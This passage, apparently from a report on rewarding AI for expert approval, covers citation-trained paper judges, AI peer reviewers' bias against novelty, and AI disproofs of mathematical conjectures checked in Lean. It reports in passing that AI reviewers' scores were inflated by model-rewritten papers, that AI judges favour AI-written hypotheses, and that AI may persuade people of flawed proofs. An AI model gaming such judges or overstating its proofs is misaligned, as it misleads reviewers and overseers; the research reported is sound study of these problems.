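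Patients' records would have helped more at that time. Records that followed people for a year would have shown ulcers returning after cimetidine, so a model rewarded for lasting cures would have learned that the standard treatment seldom provided one. Learning that antibiotics did better still required a trial, because hardly any of those patients had taken antibiotics for their ulcers.

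## AI rewarded for what scientists cite and reviewers accept

Rubrics take up physicians' time, and patients' outcomes take years to observe. Scientists already judge research in their ordinary work by citing some papers and ignoring others. Reviewers also score papers and grant proposals, and some conferences publish the scores. Researchers have trained AI systems on citations and tested language models as reviewers.

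### A judge trained to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach language models to recognise and propose research with long-term impact. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher citation count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

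The judge reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In tests, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table gives the results for their best judge, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. ICLR is a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews.

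| What the judge had to pick | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cited paper, published up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More cited paper, published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Paper with higher ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Paper with more online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The tests used pairs with clear winners, so accuracy would be lower on closer pairs. In the ICLR test, for example, the typical gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale.

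The judge must have learned more than the reputations of particular papers, because it scored 83.1% on the 2025 papers, which appeared after its training data ended. The ICLR result bears more directly on expert approval, because the judge predicted review scores well without being trained on them. Learning what scientists cite apparently teaches a model much of what reviewers like, so citations are not an independent check on expert approval.

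### An idea generator rewarded for winning comparisons

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up projects. The judge compares every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A proposal that beats five of the seven others earns 5/7, or about 0.71. A proposal that narrowly loses every comparison earns zero, just as it would if it lost them all by a wide margin.

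Three leading language models then voted on whether the trained generator or its untrained version had the better idea. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of 200 contests. But when the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training for a language model's approval, and citations contributed less. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the votes do not show that the ideas would work.

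The choice of starting papers also matters, because a generator that always builds on highly cited work starts from what the field already values. In 1925, a generator given the papers that American geologists cited most would have started largely from work that assumed the continents don't move.

### Papers that scientists recognise late

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can expect in the future, which would give full credit to work that succeeds late. But they had to use the citations papers had received so far. They counted citations to the 2025 papers up to 22 July 2026, when those papers were between about 7 and 19 months old.

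Matching papers by date is sensible because older papers have had longer to collect citations, but it gives the slower paper in a pair no extra time to catch up. Suppose paper A receives 20 citations a year for three years and 5 a year after that, while paper B receives 2 a year for five years and 40 a year after that. After two years, A leads by 40 to 4. B overtakes A in the seventh year and leads by 210 to 95 after ten.

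| Years since publication | Citations of A | Citations of B | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4 | A is better |
| 6 | 75 | 50 | A is better |
| 7 | 80 | 90 | None, since the gap is too small |
| 10 | 95 | 210 | B is better |

A judge trained on labels from the first six years would learn to prefer A. Unusual papers often seem to gather citations slowly at first. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and measured novelty by whether an article combined earlier knowledge in new ways. They found strong evidence that novel papers gain recognition late and are less likely to be among the most cited in the short term. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) suggests one reason is that contemporaries defend existing ideas and recognition comes later from other fields.

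Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers with high potential may receive few citations at first and become highly influential later, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time. Their training data already includes older papers, which helps because a paper from the 1990s has had decades to be recognised. A developer could train only on such papers, but the judge would then learn an earlier generation's taste.

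Citations can also favour mistaken dissent, because researchers cite papers to refute them. Every published failure to reproduce cold fusion, for example, had reason to cite the 1989 announcement. After 18 months, a judge trained on citations would probably have ranked the announcement above most sound chemistry of that year. Counting citations therefore favours dissent that attracts immediate attention over dissent that people ignore, regardless of which is right.

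### How human reviewers score novel proposals

Human reviewers also mark down unusual work, so an AI reviewer that does the same may be no worse than the people it replaces. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on this, run within a grant competition at an American medical school. In it, 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 on hormone-related disease, for a total of 2,130 scores. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

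A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A straight-line fit to 689 scores with enough background data put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel on a 10-point scale (standard error 0.64), or about one standard deviation of the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

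Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers gave scores about 1 point lower than the most distant ones, and because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness probably caused the difference. It is less certain that novelty itself lowered scores, because novelty can't be randomly assigned to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the applicant's publication record, but could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

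### Measuring disruption

Some studies of AI reviewers use an index of disruption instead of novelty. It assumes that if a paper has replaced earlier work, later papers will cite it without citing the work it built on. As Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) explain in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, the formula is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite its references but not the paper. If these are 60, 20 and 120, D is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2. D runs from −1 for work that consolidates earlier research to 1 for work that displaces it.

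Researchers dispute what the index measures. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that it shows whether a paper displaced its own most cited reference, not how innovative the paper was. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes that papers with few references tend to get inflated scores. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum score.

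Zhou and colleagues describe a recent argument over a replacement for D. Huang and Xie argued that D falls mechanically as reference lists lengthen, and proposed 1D, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. Lin, Yang and Wu replied that 1D has the opposite fault and rises with longer lists.

Zhou and colleagues used 10.7 million papers to test whether eight versions could pick out work associated with major honours. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen honoured paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

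| Honour | Papers | D | 1D | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 35 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards | 196 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 247 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

None of the eight measures both beat guessing for every honour and added useful information to a citation count. The test favours citation counts, because prize committees usually choose work that scientists have already recognised, and Zhou and colleagues concede that prizes are only a convenient substitute for disruption. Even so, Lasker-winning papers usually score lower on D than ordinary ones, so a reviewer who dislikes papers with a high D is not necessarily wrong.

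### AI reviewers and disruptive papers

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) had nine openly available language models review papers from a collection of 28,033, mostly from machine-learning conferences. For a subset, it compared human and model scores with the papers' disruption and citations after publication. Human reviewers and the model gpt-oss-120b both tended to give disruptive papers lower scores, with correlations of −0.09 for the humans and −0.21 for the model. The model's scores tracked citations over five years slightly better than human scores did, with a correlation of 0.21 against 0.14.

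These effects are small. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in rankings. In a follow-up experiment on the same subset, Akella and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b results for 339 papers. If the correlations come from a similar number, chance alone would typically shift each by about 0.05. The models may also have learned during training which papers became famous, which would make them seem better at predicting citations than they are.

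In the same study, however, human scores fell slightly as papers became more novel (−0.10), while most models' scores rose slightly (about 0.04 to 0.10). *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI reviewers are more conservative than people.

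The papers a model picks also depend on how it reviews them. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the small model GPT-4o mini which of two conference papers was better. They repeated this for many random pairs and combined the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Among 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, those the model would have accepted received 20.00 citations on average. When the same model rated each paper instead, its choices averaged 11.41, compared with 8.56 for random acceptance.

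Human reviewers' choices averaged 19.36, so the comparison method did about as well as people and much better than AI ratings. It may have done slightly better than it seems, because the papers that humans accepted gained extra attention from the conference.

The two sets of papers differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each abstract was from the most similar one at the same conference. The AI's top choices were less distinctive than the human ones at all five conferences they examined, and the difference was statistically significant at three. Ten institutions produced 37.2% of the AI's top choices at ICLR 2024, compared with 26.7% of the human ones. In learning theory, one of the more mathematical areas, the AI accepted 12% of papers, while humans accepted 50%. A more capable model might understand the mathematics better, so that gap may be weak evidence about current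 systems.

### When every reviewer notices the same things

Papers have several reviewers partly because different people notice different faults and merits. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers at ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Across different papers, these reviews were more alike than the others, averaging 0.486 against 0.467 on a measure of similarity in wording and content. The gap is about 0.29 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

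The gap in similarity was much larger when the researchers used AI systems to generate new reviews for 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews, a difference of 1.47 standard deviations. The AI systems' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

Agreement can be a good sign if the reviewers are all detecting the same real quality. But human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did, and AI scores were easy to inflate. When a language model rewrote papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers, without adding new results, those scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

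When reviewers at different journals judge alike, an unorthodox paper rejected by one journal is less likely to be accepted by another. Suppose one panel in five would accept such a paper. If three journals use independent panels, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three use the same AI judge, and it has a 20% chance of accepting the paper, the chance stays at 20% because all three journals get the same verdict. Two journals rejected Morley's explanation of the magnetic stripes, but one of them later published Vine and Matthews's version.

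Researchers would also adapt to such a judge. Liu and colleagues model this as a game in which authors choose between safe papers designed for acceptance and exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. The advantage of safe papers is α + βy, where y is the share of superficial reviews. With α = −0.2 and β = 0.5, authors do better with exploratory research until 40% of reviews are superficial, and better with safe papers above that share. More safe papers can then increase reviewers' workload, which encourages more superficial reviews. The numbers are illustrative, and the model shows only that such a cycle is possible.

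### AI that seldom rejects an idea

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges are too generous, which seems to conflict with the picture of a conservative judge. The researchers extracted the research question from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 language models propose hypotheses to answer it, and asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

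Language models that rated the same hypotheses gave nearly all of them scores in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists scored weak ones harshly. No AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. AI judges also favoured AI-generated hypotheses. DeepSeek-R1 gave these an average novelty score of 7.30 on a 9-point scale, compared with 6.20 for the scientists' own hypotheses.

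A judge that scores proposals too generously can still favor familiar ones over disruptive ones. It might give familiar proposals 7.4 and disruptive ones 7.1. If a funder supports everything above 6, both get money, but so do weak proposals. If the funder can afford only the top tenth, the disruptive proposals all lose. Training on win rates works like the second case, because only the order matters. The two findings are therefore compatible, though nobody has shown that one judge has both faults on the same set of proposals.

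AI systems also seldom proposed that an expected effect is absent. Scientists proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed it far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed no effect, none of the models did. A system that rarely proposes that something doesn't work would seldom suggest the kind of trial that overturns an accepted medical practice.

The scientists had conservative tastes too. A hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did, and they preferred ideas close to their own. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientists had rated more novel 69% of the time. Bao and colleagues call what it learned "current taste", which will need updating as fields change. An agent rewarded by that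 model would learn the scientists' caution.

### Testing a trained judge against a panel

An AI judge's agreement with human reviewers cannot show whether it is better or worse than they are. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.186 between individual reviewers' scores, and notes that nobody knows how good reviewers are at choosing the best proposals.

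A fair comparison would give the panel and the judge the same proposals on the same date and let each accept the same number. Years later, people who do not know which proposals each accepted would record whether the central claims held up. Citations would be an unsuitable measure because they would favour a judge trained on them. The funder would also have to support some rejected proposals, chosen by lottery, because nobody can show that a claim is correct without testing it. The judge would be worse than the panel if it accepted fewer correct dissents without also accepting fewer mistaken ones.

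Comparing how often the panel and the judge accept correct dissents would take a very large study. If the panel accepts 30% and the judge accepts 15%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 120 correct dissents. If only 2% of dissenting proposals are correct, researchers would have to follow about 6,000 proposals to find that many.

Old conference papers offer a quicker test for late recognition. ICLR's public review scores go back to 2017, so researchers could find pairs of papers in which one had more citations after two years and the other had more after eight. A judge that perfectly predicted two-year citations would pick the wrong paper in every pair. If the original reviewers had preferred the eventual leader in 45% of pairs and the judge did so in 25%, the judge would be worse than the reviewers at recognizing papers that gain citations late. As in historical backtesting,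 the judge must not have learned from later text which papers became famous.

Funders that use AI to screen proposals could collect better evidence of whether it marks down good work. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a language model to flag the weakest proposals, which two human experts then check quickly. The foundation rejects a flagged proposal without full review only if both experts also think it weak. If each expert independently had a 20% chance of seeing merit in an unorthodox proposal, 36% of the unorthodox proposals the model flagged would go to full review. The foundation could follow those that win funding and see how many of their claims hold up. If their claims held up as often as those of proposals the model hadn't flagged, that would be evidence that the model had been marking down good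 work.

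## Mathematical conjectures that AI disproved

In mathematics, an agent that contradicts the experts can sometimes prove that it is right, whereas a funder who wants to know whether a rejected proposal was right has to pay for the research and wait. In 2026, AI systems disproved several famous conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians have proposed but not proved. Not every disproof went against expert opinion, because mathematicians had believed some of these conjectures much more firmly than others.

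### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Nine points spaced 1 apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a 3 by 3 grid with the same spacing gives 12. For n points, a row gives n − 1 pairs and a large square grid gives about 2n.

A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point is at distance 1 from the point five steps along its row, and also from the point three steps across and four steps up. Counting every direction, each point far from the edge has 12 points at distance 1, so a large grid of n points has about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√325, each has 24. Erdős matched the spacing to the number of points and got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that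 the exponent for the best possible arrangement does too.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the number of pairs per point to rise tenfold, but the conjecture rules out any fixed δ, however small. The best known upper limit on the exponent is still 4/3, from 1984.

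### How the disproof works

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The disproof replaces them with larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the argument:

1. Each number in the new system corresponds to a point in each of f separate planes. Take all the numbers whose points lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane.
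2. Find many special numbers that lie at distance exactly 1 from the centre in all f planes. Adding one of these to any other number moves its point by exactly 1 in every plane.
3. Keep one plane and discard the rest. No two numbers land on the same point, and the unit distances remain.

The number of unit distances then grows faster than the number of points as f increases. As a made-up example, suppose there are at most 100^f points and at least 110^f unit distances. The exponent is then at least log 110/log 100, or about 1.02, however large f becomes.

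The lattice of numbers must not spread out as f grows, since that would cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build endless towers of number systems that avoid this. In such a tower, a single ordinary prime, such as 101, can split into more and more factors, which supply the special numbers. The simplified version raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture.

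Sawin explains why specialists could miss this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one new number system and take more and more of its points. Every system gives the same rate as the Gaussian integers when used this way, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The rate improves only if the number system also grows as points are added.

### How widely mathematicians believed Erdős

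Noga Alon, a leading specialist, and his colleagues write that "perhaps most experts" believed the conjecture, and Alon himself calls it the common belief. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. These statements all date from after the disproof, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reports that Erdős's own writings show he consistently believed the conjecture. Bloom thinks most people who worked on it were therefore trying to prove it.

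Jacob Tsimerman was one of the exceptions. He had briefly looked for a counterexample at a colleague's suggestion but found none. He had considered letting the number systems grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic".

Here AI did go against what most experts expected, but the consensus was milder than the one Warren met when doctors told him the stomach was sterile. Mathematicians called the statement a conjecture because they knew nobody had proved it, so it would not have met Vickers's test for a secure claim. A mathematician who doubted it risked wasted time but not ridicule, and Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Mathematicians never went through a period of rejecting the claim that he was wrong, because it came with a proof. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians OpenAI asked to check the argument, says it did not take him long to be convinced.

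The consensus mainly affected what people worked on. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as it spent studying the AI's solution. But she says that without that solution, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The second conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes like the cube but in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges in the shortest route along its edges between any two corners. On a cube it is 3, for opposite corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of facets (flat sides) minus the number of dimensions. This limit is 6 − 3 = 3 for a cube and 8 − 3 = 5 for an octahedron. Santos gives the octahedron's actual diameter as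 2.

Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's version in 2010 without AI. According to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*, his counterexample had 43 dimensions, and the smallest now known has 19. Mathematicians turned to a weaker statement, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It lets the diameter exceed Hirsch's limit, but only up to some fixed polynomial in the numbers of facets and dimensions, such as the square or the tenth power of the number of facets.

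OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. Its system constructed a family of polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow every polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result is stronger than was needed to disprove the conjecture. The diameters still outgrow every polynomial if each step can go between any two corners of the same face, provided the dimension of that face grows slowly enough. The smallest polytope in the construction apparently has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

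The result matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The textbook version moves from corner to corner of a polytope, so it can't always be fast if some of these paths are extremely long. Huiberts expects little practical effect because working software differs from the textbook version.

Experts had no consensus on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for this disproof to overturn. Huiberts, a researcher in the field, reports that some of her colleagues expected the conjecture to be true and others false, while "most would not wager on either option". Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that set out to "prove or disprove" it. An agent trained on these experts' approval would have had no strong majority to follow.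 OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of Kalai's other collaboration, on the same day as the disproof, so its work was not uniformly contrarian.

It is less clear whether two other disproofs from 2026 overturned an expert consensus. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes a 216-character counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Fable 5. The conjecture's age does not show how many people believed it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, has a running time that grows exponentially. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. They could have done so without believing it.

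### What a proof checker changes

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so mathematicians' expectations do not affect the result. Huiberts had not read the Hirsch disproof when she wrote about it, but noted that "they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim".

An agent trained on mathematicians' approval of its opinions would presumably have said, almost always, that Erdős's conjecture was true. That answer would have been defensible before May 2026. An agent rewarded for proofs that pass a checker would get full reward for a valid disproof and none for repeating the popular opinion.

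Such a reward can give an agent reason to look for a disproof of a conjecture it believes. Suppose it thinks the conjecture is 95% likely to be true. If the conjecture is true, one in 2,000 proof attempts succeeds, and if it is false, one in 50 searches for a counterexample succeeds. A proof attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.0005, or about 0.0005, and a search for a counterexample with probability 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. The search is about twice as likely to succeed, so the reward supports pursuing a theory that the agent does not accept. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning on Erdős's problem, reports that most of it went into trying to build a counterexample.

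Expert approval of written proofs would be a weaker reward. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

### What people still have to check

A checker verifies a proof of the statement someone wrote in Lean, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. In Erdős's problem, δ must stay the same as n grows. If a careless translation let δ vary with n, an ordinary grid would satisfy the statement, and Lean would correctly accept the proof even though the result was worthless. For example, 100 points in a 10 by 10 grid give 180 pairs at distance 1, or about 100^1.13.

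Johan Commelin, who directs an initiative that maintains a library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that only human experts can establish that a Lean statement matches the intended result. He also said that some of the Lean proofs in OpenAI's large October release appeared to prove less than the accompanying papers did. Szeider checked the Lean statement for the exponential time hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it was a correct version of the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refuted the hypothesis.

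Human readers checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture first, and Lean versions followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older published theorems. The researchers compared their wording of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

Many results still have no Lean proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of the October results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers from that release because of a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in his area were too vague to count as proofs. Those papers still have to satisfy human experts.

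### What OpenAI discloses about training

OpenAI describes the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture as a new general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which rewards it used in training or whether mathematicians rated any answers. Developers commonly train general-purpose models on both human preferences and automatically checked answers, so expert ratings may well have played a part. If so, they did not stop the model from contradicting most experts on this question.

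The other disclosures leave the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI had not named the model or disclosed its instructions, its computing time or how much people steered it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, says the model wrote the Lean proofs after finding the arguments. Lean therefore checked the finished work, but this does not show that it supplied the reward in training. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an older system that the company did build specifically to prove theorems in Lean.

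A more informative experiment would train two copies of one model, one on mathematicians' ratings of its answers and the other on checked proofs. Researchers would then give both copies conjectures that are false but widely believed, and count the disproofs. They would also ask each copy for a quick opinion without a proof, because a model might repeat the consensus in conversation and still refute it when given time to work.

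### Trials and measurements as slow checkers

In medicine and geology, the nearest thing to a proof checker is a trial or a measurement. Both can show that experts are wrong, as the 1988 ulcer trial and Vienna's mortality figures eventually did, but they are slower, less certain and much more expensive.

An agent can try more unlikely ideas when failed attempts use few resources and do little harm. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372, of which 78 were counterexamples. The other 3,600 or so attempts used computing time but harmed nobody. Testing 4,000 unorthodox treatments on 100 patients each would take 400,000 patients, and most of those given the new treatments would probably gain nothing or be worse off.

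A good medical trial also leaves more room for doubt than a valid proof, which settles the matter. An unlikely claim can still be more likely false than true after one positive trial. One counterexample refutes a general mathematical statement, but a single patient's recovery or death seldom refutes a medical theory.

Formal proof can help with parts of a scientific dispute. A proof checker could confirm how many neutrons a watt of ordinary fusion heat should produce, or how long a 10-micron particle takes to fall 2 metres under stated assumptions. It could also have confirmed Jeffreys's calculation about the forces Wegener proposed, but only evidence about the Earth could show that continents move by a different mechanism.

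Nobody needs permission to run the proof checker Lean, but a clinical trial needs money, patients and usually the consent of people who may already think the idea is wrong. Klein blocked the inquiry in Vienna, and Greek officials refused to allow Lykoudis's trial. If a developer rewarded a medical agent only for advice that trials had confirmed, the reward would still depend on expert approval, because experts would decide which trials took place.
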